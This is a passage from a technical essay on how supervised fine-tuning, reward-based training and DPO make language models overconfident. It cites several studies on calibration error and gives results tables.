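The overconfidence also extended to other question sets. After fine-tuning on ARC-Easy, Llama3-8B had an ECE of 18.25% on ARC-Challenge and 6.72% on SciQ, close to the figures for models fine-tuned on those sets directly. One would expect this if fine-tuning raises the scale of the logits in general.

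The pattern also appears early. Xie and colleagues used an early checkpoint of the model to limit its confidence later in training. For Llama3-8B on both ARC datasets, the best checkpoint to use was the pretrained model itself. Later checkpoints gave a higher ECE and hardly changed the accuracy.

### Known facts and new facts

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tracked accuracy and mean confidence on test questions during fine-tuning. They first asked the model each training question several times, and classed the question as known if its answer agreed with what the model had already learned, and otherwise as unknown. They then fine-tuned an instruction-trained Llama3-8B on six sets of equal size, ranging from entirely unknown to entirely known questions.

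Calibration worsened as the share of known questions grew. When the model trained on only known questions, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps but test confidence kept rising, until mean confidence exceeded 85% on both right and wrong answers. When it trained on only unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. The overall pattern also appeared in three other models and with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA.

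The growth of margins after a correct prediction would explain this. When fine-tuned on known questions, the model gets most examples right from the start, as an image classifier does only late in training. On unknown questions, it makes errors at first, which limit its confidence.

However, leaving out known questions doesn't reliably improve calibration. Removing a quarter of them improved it on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions.

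Wang, Shi and colleagues therefore keep all the questions and add a penalty on high confidence, such as label smoothing, only where the training loss is already low, meaning that the model is already confident in the correct answer. They set the loss threshold at the value that best separates the questions the model currently gets right from those it gets wrong, using a sample of the training questions. The table shows test ECE for Llama3-8B. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which noun from earlier in the text fills a gap, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions.

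| Questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | With temperature scaling | Label smoothing on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 11.2% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.5% | 12.3% | 4.8% |
| WinoGrande, small | 20.5% | 15.4% | 8.9% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 14.8% | 11.5% | 4.1% |
| BoolQ | 9.5% | 7.7% | 2.0% |

Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Applying the penalty to every question lowered accuracy, because the model then learned less from the unknown questions. Temperature scaling helped much less here than it usually does for image classifiers. The fitted temperatures may have been poor, since the validation set for the smallest dataset had only 80 questions.

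On ARC-Challenge, ordinary fine-tuning gave an accuracy of 81.4% and an ECE of 16.5%. Xie and colleagues found almost the same accuracy and overconfidence, although one group started from a base model and the other from an instruct model.

### Fine-tuning can also improve calibration

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on seven tasks, and its average ECE fell from 16.3% to 3.4%. They argue that supervised fine-tuning, which uses cross-entropy on example answers, favours calibration because it fits the model's probabilities to frequencies in the data.

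That argument fails if each question occurs with only one answer and the model can memorise it, as with the blurry photographs. The effect of fine-tuning also depends on how well calibrated the model is beforehand. Their model had already been through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and was overconfident, so fine-tuning could improve its calibration. The same training could make a well-calibrated base model worse.

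Their confidence measure also varies with the task. For classification, it is the probability of the chosen label. For open questions, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". One model, GLM-4, had an ECE of 1.6% on a sentence-completion task by the first measure and 31.5% on trivia questions by the second. Both the task and the measure differ, but good calibration on the first task did not carry over to the second.

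### Preference training needs no memorised questions

After supervised fine-tuning, developers often train a model on human preferences between pairs of replies. Some use reinforcement learning, with a reward model that predicts which replies people prefer. Others use direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs directly.

Reward alone can produce overconfidence, even if every training question is new. Suppose that on questions the model can't tell apart, answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. If the model gives A with probability p, its expected reward is

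0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

This is highest at p = 1, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at p = 0.6. Developers often penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. If p starts at 0.6 and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best odds for A are (0.6/0.4) × e^(0.2/0.1) = 11.1, which is a probability of 0.92.

Such a model would be 92% confident and 60% accurate on both training questions and new ones. The accuracy gap and the confidence gap would both be zero, so all 32 points of overconfidence would come from the last term of the identity given earlier, training confidence minus training accuracy. Comparing confidence with accuracy on the training questions would reveal this overconfidence, but the same comparison can't reveal it in a classifier that has memorised its training set.

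DPO works differently but also pushes towards extremes. Its loss for a pair of replies is ln(1 + e^(−m)), the two-class cross-entropy from earlier. The margin m now measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other, and a larger margin always lowers the loss.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that this makes models favour one reply more strongly than people do. They say the tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct. The table shows three models trained with DPO and tested on general, medical and science questions. The last two columns show results after light supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 such questions.

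| Model | Accuracy after DPO | ECE after DPO | ECE with temperature scaling | Accuracy after fine-tuning | ECE after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 62.3% | 19.5% | 11.3% | 64.1% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 62.1% | 15.6% | 6.7% | 66.1% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.3% | 20.1% | 8.0% | 65.1% | 6.5% |

Xiao and colleagues chose these models because they were poorly calibrated, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. The official Llama-3.1-8B was fairly well calibrated in their tests. Nakkiran and colleagues make a cleaner comparison of three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that was also trained with DPO.

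### Long replies and stated confidence

The evidence so far concerns the probability of a letter, a label or a short answer. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested twelve confidence scores on translations, free-text answers and worked mathematics, using scores based on token probabilities or on agreement between sampled replies. Fine-tuning tended to make the probability-based scores too high. When asked whether lightning ever strikes twice in the same place, one model answered correctly with a score of 0.39 before fine-tuning and incorrectly with a score of 0.70 afterwards.

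The paper uses "calibration" for how well a score ranks good replies above bad ones, which is different from ECE. Fine-tuning worsened this ranking in 112 of 216 combinations of model, task and score, and improved it in 104. The near-even split may be partly an artefact, because the results for average token entropy are almost exactly the negatives of those for average token probability, as would happen if the calculation treated high entropy as high confidence.

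Stated confidence can be far less informative than the probabilities. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between models' stated confidence and their accuracy. After training, estimates from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values, reached a correlation of 0.73 on test questions. The two results differ in both the training and the method of reading confidence, and a high correlation doesn't rule out overconfidence.

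*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested three ways of explicitly asking models for their confidence. Instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than base models with all three, regardless of the chat format used in the prompt.
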